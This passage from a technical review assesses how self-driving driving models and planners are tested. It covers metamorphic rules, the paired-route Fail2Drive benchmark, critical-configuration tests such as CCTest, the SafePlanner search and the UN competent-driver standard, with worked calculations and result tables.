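In *AUTOMT*, Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025) examined their rules more thoroughly. Their system uses large language models to turn 38 provisions of German traffic law and 72 of California's into metamorphic relations. For instance, the duty to stop at a red light becomes a rule that a car approaching an intersection should slow down if the tester adds a red light. Other AI models then choose a rule that suits a recorded scene, edit the image and generate a short video from it.

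The researchers tested six fairly simple driving models, which predict a speed and a steering angle from recorded images. With the AI-generated rules, 9 to 28% of the altered scenes led to a violation, depending on the model and the country, compared with 5 to 16% for nine rules written by people. The AI-generated rules covered a wider range of changes, including dust storms and school buses, which probably explains much of the difference. But four of the six models receive only a single image, which contains little information about speed, so their frequent failure to slow down is not surprising. The editing was also unreliable, with only 41% of the generated German scenes and 48% of the Californian ones passing the automatic validity checks.

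Three specialists in metamorphic testing compared the rules with the law and agreed with them in 93% of ratings for Germany and 94% for California. Fifteen licensed drivers then judged the models' responses in 118 pairs of scenes, and here agreement was much lower:

| | Drivers found the response unreasonable | Drivers found it reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Rule violated | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| Rule satisfied | 19.0% | 36.9% |

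The rules and the drivers agreed in 66.2% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance given these proportions. Liang and colleagues give the false positive rate as 14.8%, but that is a share of all cases. Drivers rejected about a third of the violations that the rules flagged, and saw a problem in about a third of the cases that passed. The drivers often disagreed with each other, so their judgement is not a firm standard either. Still, the gap between 93% and 66% suggests that a rule can summarise the law fairly well but be a poor test of a particular response.

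### When the rule is wrong

Some rules fail because they leave out a condition. One of AutoMT's rules required the car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appeared, which makes no sense if the car is already driving at 40 km/h. Another required it to keep its current speed at a green light, even if it was standing still. Liang and colleagues match rules to scenes in which the car is moving or exceeds the limit, but this only works for conditions someone has thought of.

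A deeper problem with the no-change rule in CausalAgents is that a road user can be informative without directly influencing the driver. Suppose a self-driving car is the last in a queue travelling at 15 m/s, and the car at the front brakes. A good model might predict that the self-driving car will start braking two seconds later, at 2 m/s². Roelofs and colleagues expected labellers to mark only the car directly ahead. When the others are deleted, the input no longer contains any sign of the coming braking, so the model predicts constant speed. Its predicted position after five seconds is then 9 m too far ahead, and the benchmark counts this as a lack of robustness, although the model had used the distant cars correctly.

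Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023), in *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, criticise the labels for missing such indirect effects. Road users who are irrelevant individually may also matter together. If two pedestrians block a lane, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both clears the way. Human labellers would probably mark both pedestrians as relevant here, but could easily miss subtler combinations. In a simulated crowd, where the researchers could replay the same scene with and without each person, a pedestrian often changed course once more than two "irrelevant" neighbours had been removed. Some of the large effect of deleting everyone labelled irrelevant at once in the 2022 tests may therefore have been a correct response, although a predicted right turn on a straight road is wrong regardless of the labels. Rahimi and colleagues also found that existing models were already partly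 resilient to irrelevant deletions in these simulations.

The steering rules in CoCoMagic look even weaker. One requires unchanged steering when the car's own speed changes during an avoidance manoeuvre. This is sensible at low speeds, where the same steering produces roughly the same path. But a car that has to move 2 m sideways within 20 m, using two equal curves, needs a radius of 50 m for each curve. At 10 m/s the sideways acceleration is 10² / 50 = 2 m/s², which is comfortable. At 20 m/s it would be 8 m/s², close to the limit of grip on a dry road and beyond it on a wet one. The faster car should start earlier and spread the move over 40 m, which increases the radius to 200 m, brings the acceleration back to 2 m/s², and reduces the steering angle to about a quarter. This smaller angle would violate the rule unless the tolerance were very wide. Another rule requires the same steering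 when the obstacle becomes larger, although a wider obstacle may need a wider detour.

Yousefizadeh and colleagues argue that a rule violation confirms a safety-relevant problem. That is true only if the rule is correct for the scene. The speed rules are more reliable than the steering rules, so the 296 speed differences are better evidence than the 63 steering differences. Even the speed rules have exceptions, such as when the added vehicle is far ahead and pulling away.

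### Passing every rule and hitting the pedestrian

The opposite error, passing an unsafe car, is just as possible. For example, a car might drive through a town at 20 m/s and slow to 17 m/s when a tester places a pedestrian in its lane 30 m ahead. It slows to 16 m/s in rain and 15 m/s at night, and its steering never changes, whatever else the tester adds. This car satisfies the speed and steering rules, but it reaches the pedestrian in less than two seconds.

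AutoMT produced a milder case of this. After it added a red light, a driving model slowed down but didn't stop. The response passed because the rule required only a lower speed, although the drivers wanted a complete stop. Yousefizadeh and colleagues accept that satisfying a relation doesn't rule out other faults. The obvious remedy is to add requirements for each scene on its own, such as stopping before the line or never touching a pedestrian. A simulator can check these directly, even when the ideal speed is unknown.

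## Fail2Drive: the same road with one thing changed

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) introduced a benchmark that measures how well complete driving models cope when one feature of a familiar scene changes. It consists of 100 pairs of routes in the simulator CARLA, and the routes in each pair have the same location and traffic but differ in one feature. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes. When a wall blocked the road, the four strongest models failed every time.

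### A hundred pairs of routes

The routes average 219 m, so each contains a single situation. On the familiar route of a pair, the car meets a standard CARLA situation or simply an open road. The changed route adds or alters one thing, which belongs to one of 17 scenario classes in four categories:

- **Robustness:** The change is irrelevant, such as a construction site in the opposite lane or a picture of a child on a bus stop. The car should drive on.
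- **Visual, lateral:** The car has to steer around something unfamiliar, such as a construction site without its warning sign.
- **Visual, longitudinal:** The car has to slow down or stop for an unfamiliar reason, such as a pig crossing the road or a car ahead that brakes without brake lights.
- **Behavioural:** The car has to do something that standard CARLA data rarely include, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

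The robustness category is similar to CausalAgents, which deletes irrelevant road users, but it adds objects instead and scores the driving itself. The rules forbid training on the new scenes.

Without paired routes, a low score could come from a sharp bend or heavy traffic rather than from the unfamiliar object. Pairing removes that ambiguity, but the change within a pair isn't always small. In three of the four behavioural classes, the familiar route is an open road with ordinary driving, while the other route requires the car to stop or to follow pedestrians. A fall in the score therefore partly reflects a harder task.

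### Calculating the generalization gap

The driving score is the percentage of a route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction and averaged over all routes. The success rate is the share of routes that the car finishes in time without any infraction. If a car drives one route perfectly and completes another with one collision, which has a penalty factor of 0.6, its driving score is (100 + 60) / 2 = 80 and its success rate is 50%.

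Gerstenecker and colleagues combine the two in a harmonic mean, which stays closer to the lower value:

harmonic mean = 2 × driving score × success rate / (driving score + success rate)

For this car, it is 2 × 80 × 50 / 130 = 61.5.

SimLingo, a model that can also describe its driving in words, had a driving score of 82.6 and a success rate of 79.3% on familiar routes, with a harmonic mean of 80.9. On changed routes, its driving score fell to 71.7, its success rate to 55.0% and the harmonic mean to 62.2. Its generalization gap, the relative change in the harmonic mean, is therefore (62.2 − 80.9) / 80.9 = −23.1%.

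| Model | Input | Success rate, familiar | Success rate, changed | Relative change | Harmonic mean, familiar | Harmonic mean, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% | 30.3 | 27.5 |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% | 41.2 | 33.9 |
| Orion | Six cameras | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% | 52.5 | 48.5 |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% | 72.4 | 61.5 |
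| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% | 80.8 | 67.5 |
| PlanT 2.0 | True object positions | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% | 86.4 | 64.8 |

The 22.8% is the average of the relative changes in success rate. In percentage points, the average fall was 15.0.

A small gap doesn't necessarily mean a model is robust. TCP's driving score fell by only 0.8%, from 24.7 to 24.5, because TCP already drove badly on familiar routes. Relative changes also exaggerate differences between low scores. UniAD's harmonic mean in the visual lateral category rose by 84%, but only from about 7 to 13.

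### Blocked roads and printed walls

Gerstenecker and colleagues examined the four strongest models more closely. The table gives the relative change in the harmonic mean.

| Category | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |
| Visual, longitudinal | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
| Visual, lateral | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
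| Behavioural | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |

In one behavioural class, trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road. The car should stop and wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove the obstacle. PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5% and TransFuser++'s by 26.7%. In one run, TransFuser++ correctly detected the vehicle across the road but still planned to drive at full speed, and it hit the vehicle.

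A wall across the road cut the harmonic mean from around 100 to zero for all four models. Four of the five walls carried a large photograph of a road. SimLingo adjusted its path to the road in one photograph and identified a vehicle in it. But the photographs can't fully explain the failures, because the models also failed at the plain brick wall, and TransFuser++ also has lidar, which measures the distance to a wall regardless of what is printed on it. A harmonic mean of zero means that no run succeeded, but it doesn't measure how hard the cars hit the wall.

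Pedestrians walking along the lane were almost as difficult for SimLingo. It collided in 87% of these runs, and its text output often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

The lateral results suggest that the models learned to react to particular objects rather than to blocked space. When the researchers removed the warning sign from a construction site, TransFuser++'s harmonic mean fell from 33 to 0. PlanT 2.0 depended on the cones, and its score fell from 100 to 0 when only the large warning sign remained. Cones can be a useful clue that a lane is closed, but a car also has to steer around obstacles without them.

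The models coped better when they only had to slow down. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ often recognised deer and zebras, whose long legs look somewhat human, but were more likely to miss pigs and crocodiles. When the stop signs had stickers or snow on them, SimLingo's stop infractions rose from 6% to 33% of runs. It still stopped for the signs, but too far before the line, which CARLA counted as an infraction.

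The 100 pairs are spread over 17 classes, so each class has only about six. The collapse at the walls is too consistent to be chance, but smaller differences between models within a class may be due to chance.

### PlanT 2.0 fell despite perfect positions

PlanT 2.0 receives the true positions of objects from the simulator, so it can't miss a truck or misjudge its distance. Its harmonic mean still fell from 86.4 to 64.8, below that of TransFuser++, which has to find the objects itself. Perception errors therefore can't be the only cause of the generalization gap. PlanT 2.0 also steered around a mailbox that was on the centre line but not in its way, probably because the mailbox stood where a cone would in a standard construction scene.

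The last model in the benchmark, the rule-based planner PDMLite-F2D, also receives true positions. Its harmonic mean fell only from 96.3 to 94.6. Gerstenecker and colleagues built it by extending an older planner to cover the new scenarios, so the small drop is not evidence that rules generalize better. They use PDMLite-F2D mainly to check that a new scene is solvable.

The same planner can fail completely in other scenes. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) describes a test with a vending machine at the edge of the lane. The planner hit it in all 36 runs, although the free corridor was at least 2.32 m wide and the car was only 1.84 m wide. A tester who relied on this planner to check whether the scene could be solved would have wrongly concluded that the road was impassable.

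### Newer models score higher but still have a gap

SimLingo normally writes a short text about the scene before it chooses a path. In *BLUE*, Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that this text improved driving on 14.5% of routes in Bench2Drive, an older CARLA benchmark, and made it worse on 23.6%. In June 2026, they added a small network that decides at each moment whether to generate text, and left the rest of SimLingo unchanged.

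On Fail2Drive, BLUE raised SimLingo's success rate on changed routes from 55.0% to 59.0%. That is 12 more successes in 300 runs, so the gain may be partly due to chance. The gap between familiar and changed routes stayed about the same, because BLUE improved driving on familiar routes by about as much.

*AutoAgent0* (October 2026) leaves the driving model unchanged and checks each planned path against a separate estimate of the scene. If it rejects all the paths, a vision-language model chooses a recovery manoeuvre, such as waiting, reversing or passing the obstacle, and that manoeuvre goes through the same checks.

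| Model | Success rate, changed | Harmonic mean, familiar | Harmonic mean, changed | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 55.0% | 80.9 | 62.2 | −23.1% |
| BLUE | 59.0% | 84.8 | 65.6 | −22.7% |
| AlignDrive | 62.7% | 75.2 | 65.5 | −12.9% |
| BevAD | 68.7% | 85.3 | 74.9 | −12.2% |
| TFv6 | 70.7% | 91.7 | 74.8 | −18.4% |
| BridgeDrive | 75.0% | 93.3 | 78.3 | −16.0% |
| BridgeDrive with AutoAgent0 | 85.3% | 93.5 | 85.5 | −8.6% |

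Experiments with a weaker driving model, SparseDriveV2, show which parts of AutoAgent0 help. Across familiar and changed routes combined, plan checking alone cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.095 per route, but the success rate fell from 63.4% to 60.0% because a car that rejects every plan gets stuck. A better scene estimate raised the success rate to 74.0%. Recovery manoeuvres raised it to 83.4% but also increased collisions from 0.050 to 0.145 per route.

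When AutoAgent0 received the true scene instead of its own estimate, the success rate rose further, to 90.3%. So perception errors still matter, though PlanT 2.0 shows they aren't the whole problem. Speed is another obstacle to using AutoAgent0 in a real car, because the vision-language model takes seconds to choose a manoeuvre.

### When driving into an obstacle scores better than stopping

On blocked roads, the driving score can be higher for a car that pushes past the obstacle than for one that correctly stops, because the collision penalty can be smaller than the loss of points for not finishing the route. Fail2Drive reduces this problem by removing the obstacle after a minute and by also reporting the success rate.

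To test what happens when the road stays blocked, Bulat and colleagues parked two cars on opposite sides of a road and narrowed the gap between them in 12 steps, from 3.64 m to nothing. On the four narrowest settings, SimLingo never stopped and averaged a driving score of 52.2, while the models that always stopped scored about 38 to 41. BridgeDrive also never stopped, once pushing a parked car 55 m, and scored 36.1.

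The researchers propose an alternative called decision accuracy, which averages the rate at which a model passes cleanly when it can and the rate at which it stops when it should. A model that always stops gets 0.50. In tests with parked cars and with left turns across oncoming traffic, TFv6 reached 0.60 and BridgeDrive 0.26, although BridgeDrive scores higher on Fail2Drive. The order of the best and worst models stayed the same when the researchers varied how much clearance a passable gap needs.

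Narrowing the gap in steps also shows the width at which a model changes its decision, which a single pair of routes can't show. TFv6 started stopping at a width of about 2.8 m. It stopped in all 12 runs on blocked roads, but also in 8 of 24 runs where the gap was wide enough to drive through.

### Learning from an expert that sees too much

Many CARLA models learn by imitating a rule-based expert that has access to the simulator's ground-truth data. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) argues that such an expert can be a bad teacher even if it drives well. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the model's cameras show only the van, so the model may learn to brake for vans or fail to learn when to brake.

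Giving the expert exact speeds causes a similar problem. It can calculate precisely when an approaching car will arrive, so it can safely turn with very little time to spare. A model that copies this margin but misestimates the gap by 0.3 s will sometimes turn too late.

Nguyen and colleagues changed the expert to ignore road users outside the model's camera view, drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room for oncoming cars when turning. They then retrained TransFuser++ on the same amount of data. Its driving score rose from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about 2 km and from 83.6 to 84.9 on short ones. The new expert scored about the same as the old one, so the improvement came from demonstrations that were easier to copy.

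The model also tended to steer straight towards the next navigation point, even when another car or an obstacle was in the way. Giving it three navigation points instead of one, and feeding them into the network earlier, raised the two scores to 42.1 and 89.3.

TFv6, the final model, also had more training data and radar. On Fail2Drive, its harmonic mean was well above TransFuser++'s on both familiar and changed routes, but its gap was slightly larger, at 18.4% versus 16.5%. A better-matched expert can improve a model's driving overall, but it doesn't show the model what to do at a fully blocked road if the training data contain no such roads.

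Driving on new streets is a separate difficulty that Fail2Drive's pairs can't measure, because both routes in a pair are in the same place. Nguyen and colleagues tested TFv6 on routes averaging 12.4 km in a town left out of its training. It scored 4.0 out of 100, adjusted for distance, compared with 14.7 for a version trained on all towns.

### Unfamiliar cities and disturbed steering

Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Shift & Drift*, moved planners from the cities in the nuPlan benchmark to 1,182 scenes that drones recorded in four German cities and San Francisco. Many of the new scenes contain far more pedestrians and cyclists. The planners receive object positions directly, so detection errors don't affect the results.

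In a second test, they disturbed the car's own motion by adding errors to its acceleration and steering commands. In the harsher version, each disturbance x partly carries over to the next time step:

next x = x − θ × x × Δt + σ × √Δt × random number

The random number comes from a standard normal distribution, and Δt is the length of a time step. Because θ is 2 per second, about 37% of a disturbance remains after half a second. The table gives the planners' scores out of 100, with the strongest disturbance in the last column. Other road users follow their recorded paths.

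| Planner | Type | Familiar cities | New cities | Familiar cities, disturbed motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.8 | 48.1 | 70.5 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.3 | 34.0 | 42.7 |
| PLUTO | Imitation, with added rules | 92.9 | 36.7 | 63.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.9 | 37.5 | 52.9 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93.9 | 72.6 | 87.1 |

Lasting disturbances did more harm than independent ones at the same σ, although their typical size was about half as large (σ / √(2θ) = σ / 2). Diffusion Planner scored 63.4 with independent disturbances and 52.9 with lasting ones. As with tracking errors, lasting disturbances don't cancel out the way independent ones largely do. In one run, Diffusion Planner drifted out of its lane and into oncoming traffic.

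### Why the reinforcement-learning planner held up better

An imitation planner learns to reproduce recorded human driving, in which the car is nearly always close to a sensible path. A small error puts the car in a situation the recordings hardly cover, where the planner is likely to make a larger error. In reinforcement learning, the planner drives in a simulator and receives rewards for progress, safety and comfort. It tries random variations of its actions, so it often gets into awkward positions during training and learns to recover from them. Canevaro and colleagues consider this a likely reason why CaRL resists disturbances.

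They also suggest that CaRL's results in new cities may be partly due to its rewards, which closely match the benchmark's scoring, and to its training, which used both traffic that followed recordings and traffic that reacted to the car.

None of these reasons is clearly sufficient on its own. PDM-Closed also pursues goals similar to the scoring rules, yet its score nearly halved in the new cities. The imitation planners had also trained on artificially disturbed positions, yet they coped badly with lasting disturbances. Canevaro and colleagues do not determine how much each factor contributed. The comparison includes only one reinforcement-learning planner, so the result may also depend on CaRL's particular design.

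CaRL's advantage in the new cities came mainly from making more progress. It covered at least a fifth of the human driver's distance in 91% of scenes, compared with 67% for PDM-Closed. Both avoided causing a collision in 89.25% of scenes. When other vehicles reacted to the car, CaRL avoided causing collisions in 84% of scenes, compared with 90% for PDM-Closed.

The scoring may also have favoured a planner that leaves its lane to keep moving. Canevaro and colleagues allowed cars in the new cities to go up to 3 m outside the drivable area instead of 0.3 m, and halved the minimum time to collision to 0.5 s. They loosened these limits because the human drivers' recorded paths scored only about 65 under the original ones. The human drivers scored 90.7 with the looser limits, so unsuitable scoring rules can't fully explain the planners' much larger losses in the new scenes.

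### From simulated failures to deployed cars

Gerstenecker and colleagues regard robustness in CARLA as a necessary condition for robustness on real roads, though they don't argue that their results transfer directly to real cars. The condition is plausible for a model trained in CARLA, but less so for one trained on real recordings, which might fail in CARLA only because the images look artificial.

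Models trained in CARLA can also learn shortcuts. In its standard scenes, pedestrians appear only when they matter to the situation, and only emergency vehicles take the car's right of way. A model can therefore do well in training by treating every pedestrian as a hazard and assuming that every ordinary car will give way when it should. These shortcuts would work less well in training on real recordings, which contain many pedestrians who never enter the road and drivers who fail to give way.

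Real training data also contain misleading regularities. For example, nearly every towed vehicle follows its tow truck, which may be why Waymo's software misjudged the pickup in Phoenix. Simulation makes a model's reliance on such regularities much easier to find, because a tester can remove the cones from a construction site and leave everything else in place.

The size of the failures is much less likely to carry over. TFv6 trained on 73 hours of simulated driving, far less than a robotaxi company can collect. Deployed cars can also have safeguards that most of these models lack, such as Waymo's separate layer that checks each path. The AutoAgent0 results suggest that such a layer can prevent many failures. The 22.8% fall isn't an estimate of crash risk, since the benchmark gives a wall printed with a road the same weight as a badly parked car.

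How the simulator controls other traffic can also change the results. PLUTO scored 36.7 in the new cities when other vehicles followed their recorded paths, but 63.0 when they reacted to it. Real drivers react, though not always in the way a simulator assumes. Results can also vary by chance. When Bulat and colleagues repeated one CARLA run with the same settings, they got driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2 because the simulated physics diverged after a collision.

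Evidence from real data is still limited. Nguyen and colleagues found that adding simulated images to the training data slightly improved scores on three benchmarks of real recordings, for example from 85.4 to 86.4 out of 100 on NAVSIM. BLUE's method also improved a driving model's NAVSIM score, from 86.0 to 87.0. In NAVSIM, the model plans a single four-second path and the other road users don't react. Ling and colleagues caution that such results can't replace closed-loop tests before deployment.

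## Which scenario variants a car must handle: critical-configuration tests and UN rules

A failed test counts against a self-driving car only if the car could have responded safely. If another driver swerves into its lane two metres ahead, almost any car will crash, and the crash reveals little about the car's planner. One way to check whether a safe response exists is to have a rule-based planner drive the scene first, as Fail2Drive did, but this method is unreliable.

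The limit on which scenario variants a car must handle can also be calculated. A test method called CCTest calculates it from the braking and acceleration of the car under test, while UN Regulation No. 157 uses a model of a competent human driver. Two broader UN rules, adopted in June 2026, leave it to manufacturers to explain how they apply a similar standard.

### Ordering scenario variants by difficulty

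CCTest is short for critical configuration testing. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call two scenarios similar if they involve the same vehicles, in positions that imply the same traffic rules and the same topological relationships, such as which car is ahead and whose routes cross. Of two similar scenarios, one is harder if success in it implies success in the other.

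If a self-driving car can safely pull out of a side road when an approaching car is 70 m away, it should also be able to do so at 80 m. A crash at 80 m would be a clear failure of robustness.

The principle does not rank every pair of scenarios by difficulty. If the approaching car is farther away in one scenario but the queue beyond the junction leaves less room to stop, neither scenario is clearly harder. Success must also be defined the same way in both. A car that waits when the gap is 50 m has handled that scenario safely, but this does not show that it can pull out safely when the gap is 80 m.

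### Calculating the tightest safe configuration

CCTest places three cars at a junction: the car under test, an arriving car that has priority, and a stationary car beyond the junction. The calculation uses three properties of the car under test:

- B(v) is the distance it needs to stop from speed v.
- AT(v, x) is the time it needs to cover distance x while accelerating from speed v.
- AV(v, x) is its speed at the end of that distance.

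Let the car be x_e from the junction at speed v_e, with c metres to cover inside it. The stationary car is x_f beyond the junction, and the arriving car is x_a away and may drive at the speed limit v_l. Both waiting and going are safe if these conditions hold:

- The car can still stop before the junction: B(v_e) ≤ x_e.
- It can stop behind the stationary car: B(AV(v_e, x_e + c)) ≤ x_f.
- If the routes cross, it clears the junction before the other car arrives: v_l × AT(v_e, x_e + c) ≤ x_a.
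- If the routes merge, the arriving car also has room to stop behind it: v_l × AT(v_e, x_e + c) + B(v_l) ≤ x_a.

Suppose the car under test starts from rest at the edge of a 20 m junction and accelerates at 2.5 m/s². It clears the junction after 4 s, at 10 m/s. With a speed limit of 15 m/s (54 km/h), an arriving car on a crossing route must be at least 15 × 4 = 60 m away. If the routes merge and the arriving car brakes at 5 m/s², it needs another 15² / (2 × 5) = 22.5 m, or 82.5 m in total. The car under test also needs 10 m to stop behind the stationary car.

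These smallest distances form the critical configuration. If the arriving car on a crossing route is closer than 60 m, the car under test should wait. The calculation does not allow for perception errors, so a car that may overestimate the distance by 1.5 m should go only when it measures at least 61.5 m. This extra caution is acceptable in CCTest, which counts waiting as safe.

The test's difficulty depends on the car being tested. For end-to-end models, Li and colleagues measured the stopping distance, B(v), by moving an obstacle farther away until the car stopped in time. A system that brakes late therefore has a longer stopping distance and gets an easier test. Passing shows that the system's decisions suit its abilities, but those abilities may still not be good enough for traffic.

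### Eight driving systems near their limits

Li and colleagues tested four end-to-end models in CARLA: InterFuser, Transfuser, MILE and LMDrive, which uses a large language model. They compared the results with their earlier tests of four modular systems: Apollo, Autoware, LGSVL and CARLA's own autopilot. The end-to-end models reached top speeds of only 4.0 to 6.5 m/s, so they had far more time to react than a car in normal traffic.

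InterFuser's results at a yield sign show how wrong a model can be about the distance at which crossing becomes safe. From a standstill, it needed about 4.8 s to clear a 20 m junction, and the arriving car could travel at 5 m/s. Crossing was therefore safe only if that car was at least 24 m away. At each distance, the table covers the 65 runs in which the stationary car was at least 40 m beyond the junction.

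| Distance of the arriving car | Safe runs out of 65 | Usual fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 2.5 m | 0 | Hit the arriving car |
| 5, 10 and 15 m | 0 | Drove into the junction together with the arriving car |
| 20 m | 2 | Same |
| 24 m | 27 | Same |
| 25 m | 25 | Same |
| 30, 35 and 40 m | 65 | None |

Between 5 and 20 m, InterFuser should have waited but almost always went. In these runs it broke CCTest's rule that two cars may not be in the junction at once, though without colliding. Some drivers would break this rule too, for example by entering as another car leaves. The failures at 0 and 2.5 m are more serious.

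The four models had relatively few accidents when merging. In lane changes, InterFuser had 119 accidents in 730 runs (16.3%), while the other three never completed the manoeuvre, even when it was safe. At traffic lights, Transfuser never crossed and LMDrive failed every test, sometimes by turning right instead of going straight.

The modular systems had the same kinds of fault. Six of the eight systems were too cautious to change lanes, and most had trouble at yield signs. The modular systems did better at traffic lights. Li and colleagues write in one place that the end-to-end models had more faults overall and in another that the two groups failed at comparable rates, so their study is a weak basis for preferring either design.

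### Five identical runs, four different outcomes

Li and colleagues ran each configuration five times because CARLA's camera images differ slightly between runs, even when the simulated world is in the same state. LMDrive adds more randomness by sampling lidar points. The other three models always produce the same output from the same sensor data.

In one merging test, with the arriving car 11.3 m away, five runs of InterFuser produced four different outcomes: a safe merge, a safe wait, a collision in which InterFuser hit the arriving car, and a collision in which the arriving car hit InterFuser. Tiny differences in the images probably caused this, so the runs accidentally tested the effect of small perception errors. The outcome was unstable right at the distance where InterFuser switched from waiting to going. The switch has to happen somewhere in this range, but the collisions were avoidable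 because waiting was safe.

A few results also did not follow the order of difficulty. When the arriving car was 15 to 25 m away, InterFuser's merges occasionally led to collisions in configurations with more room ahead than others where all five runs were safe. In these crashes, the arriving car, which also ran InterFuser, failed to stop behind the merged car.

This does not prove that extra room made the scenario harder for InterFuser. If 5% of runs crashed regardless of the room ahead, a set of five runs would have no crash 77% of the time (0.95⁵). A tester would need far more repetitions near such a result to tell a real reversal from chance.

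### Where CCTest and the CARLA Leaderboard disagree

The CARLA Leaderboard scores long drives that mix ordinary traffic and hazards, using the same kind of driving score as Fail2Drive. InterFuser scored highest on each of four sets of routes and Transfuser came second, although Transfuser caused the most accidents in ordinary traffic. On one set, it caused 15 while following other vehicles.

InterFuser, Transfuser and LMDrive had no merging accidents on the Leaderboard, but all three had some in CCTest. The Leaderboard places other cars at random, so a critical gap rarely occurs. It also doesn't separate avoidable accidents from unavoidable ones. Other cars caused 25 (24%) of the 104 accidents in ordinary traffic, but each of these still lowered the tested model's score. Five of the Leaderboard's ten hazard types can be impossible to handle safely, such as a cyclist who rides into the side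 of the car at constant speed.

CCTest missed faults that any ordinary drive would reveal. InterFuser and MILE did well in its traffic-light test, in which the light turns yellow as the car approaches and the car has time to cross. But in a further check, InterFuser also drove through lights that were already red, so it had probably passed because it ignored traffic lights. A car can therefore pass a suite of only critical configurations for the wrong reason, so the suite should also include simple tests.

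### SafePlanner: 520 failures, mostly without a collision

A guided search can find failures without first calculating the limit. *SafePlanner*, by Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), tests Apollo's rule-based planner, which switches between modes such as following a lane and stopping at a stop sign. The researchers extracted the possible mode switches from Apollo's code and combined 30 of them with movements of one other vehicle, such as cutting in or braking. The search then varied that vehicle's position, speed and manoeuvre, favouring variants that scored highest on a measure of hazardous driving.

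It found 520 hazardous behaviours in 20,635 tests, or 2.5%. The search targeted hazardous situations, so this rate does not estimate how often Apollo fails on the road. Kim and colleagues traced the 520 cases to 15 causes. They patched four of these causes, and the associated failures disappeared without apparent side effects.

"Hazardous" covers more than crashes. In 407 cases, the car got stuck or failed its task, for example by not pulling over when told to. Another 91 cases are in two groups that include both collisions and cases where the car got stuck. Only the remaining 22 are certain to be collisions.

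In one failure, Apollo could not change lanes because the lane centres were 8 cm too far apart, a difference a human driver would not have noticed. Apollo allows a lane change only if the distance between the two centres is at most half the width of one lane plus half the width of the other, plus 0.3 m. With lanes 3.5 m wide, the limit is 1.75 + 1.75 + 0.3 = 3.8 m. In one place, the measured distance was 3.88 m, so the planner never generated a path into the next lane and the car could not reach its destination. Apollo gave no warning that the lane change was impossible.

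In another case, the car hit a stationary vehicle that it had reliably detected from about 20 m away. It could have stopped safely within about 6.5 m at Apollo's maximum braking of 6 m/s², but the planner's bias toward a smooth ride prevented full braking.

That is less clear for the 20 collisions with vehicles that cut in. Kim and colleagues started the other vehicle at a safe distance and speed, but its later movement may not have left Apollo enough time to react. Deciding which of these collisions should count against Apollo would require a standard for how quickly a car must respond.

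### A competent driver as the yardstick

UN Regulation No. 157 provides such a standard for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorways and similar roads. Its guidance on critical traffic situations includes a model of an attentive, skilled human driver. If the model driver would have avoided a collision when another vehicle cut in, the collision counts as preventable and the automated system should avoid it too. Otherwise, the collision counts as unpreventable.

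The model has these parameters for a cut-in on a dry road:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| The driver notices a possible cut-in | The other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane |
| The gap counts as dangerous | Less than 2 s to a collision at current speeds |
| The driver judges the risk | 0.4 s |
| The driver's foot moves and braking begins | 0.75 s |
| Braking reaches full strength | 0.6 s |
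| Full braking | 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s² |

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and a slower car at 10 m/s starts to move into its lane. The gap shrinks by 5 m/s × 1.15 s = 5.8 m before braking begins, by another 2.5 m while the brakes build up, and by 0.5 m under full braking, for a total of 8.8 m. The collision is therefore preventable if the gap is 10 m when the slower car passes the 0.375 m mark, but not if it is 7 m.

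A perception error shifts this boundary. If the software places the other car 0.2 m too close to the centre of its lane, and the car is moving sideways at 1 m/s, the software detects the cut-in 0.2 s late. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the gap shrinks by 1 m during that delay. To match the model driver, the system then has to react or brake faster than the driver.

The regulation also sets a fixed pass mark based on the time to collision later in the manoeuvre, once the other car has clearly crossed the lane marking. The system must avoid the collision if this time exceeds v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 s, where v is the closing speed in m/s. At 5 m/s, the limit is 0.77 s, or a gap of 3.8 m. The rule applies only if the other car keeps its speed and its sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s before the measurement.

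The standard compares every system with the same model driver, so a system that brakes late does not get an easier test, as it would in CCTest. But the standard may be too lenient. A computer can react in less than 1.15 s, so it may be able to avoid some collisions that the model driver can't. The model driver also begins to respond only when the other car leaves its usual position, whereas a careful driver might slow down earlier on seeing a truck approach the end of its lane.

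### What the 2026 rules require

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle rules adopted two much broader texts for cars that handle the entire driving task. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where authorities approve a vehicle type before it goes on sale. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is its counterpart under a separate agreement whose members include the United States. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, show that the car poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its performance after deployment.

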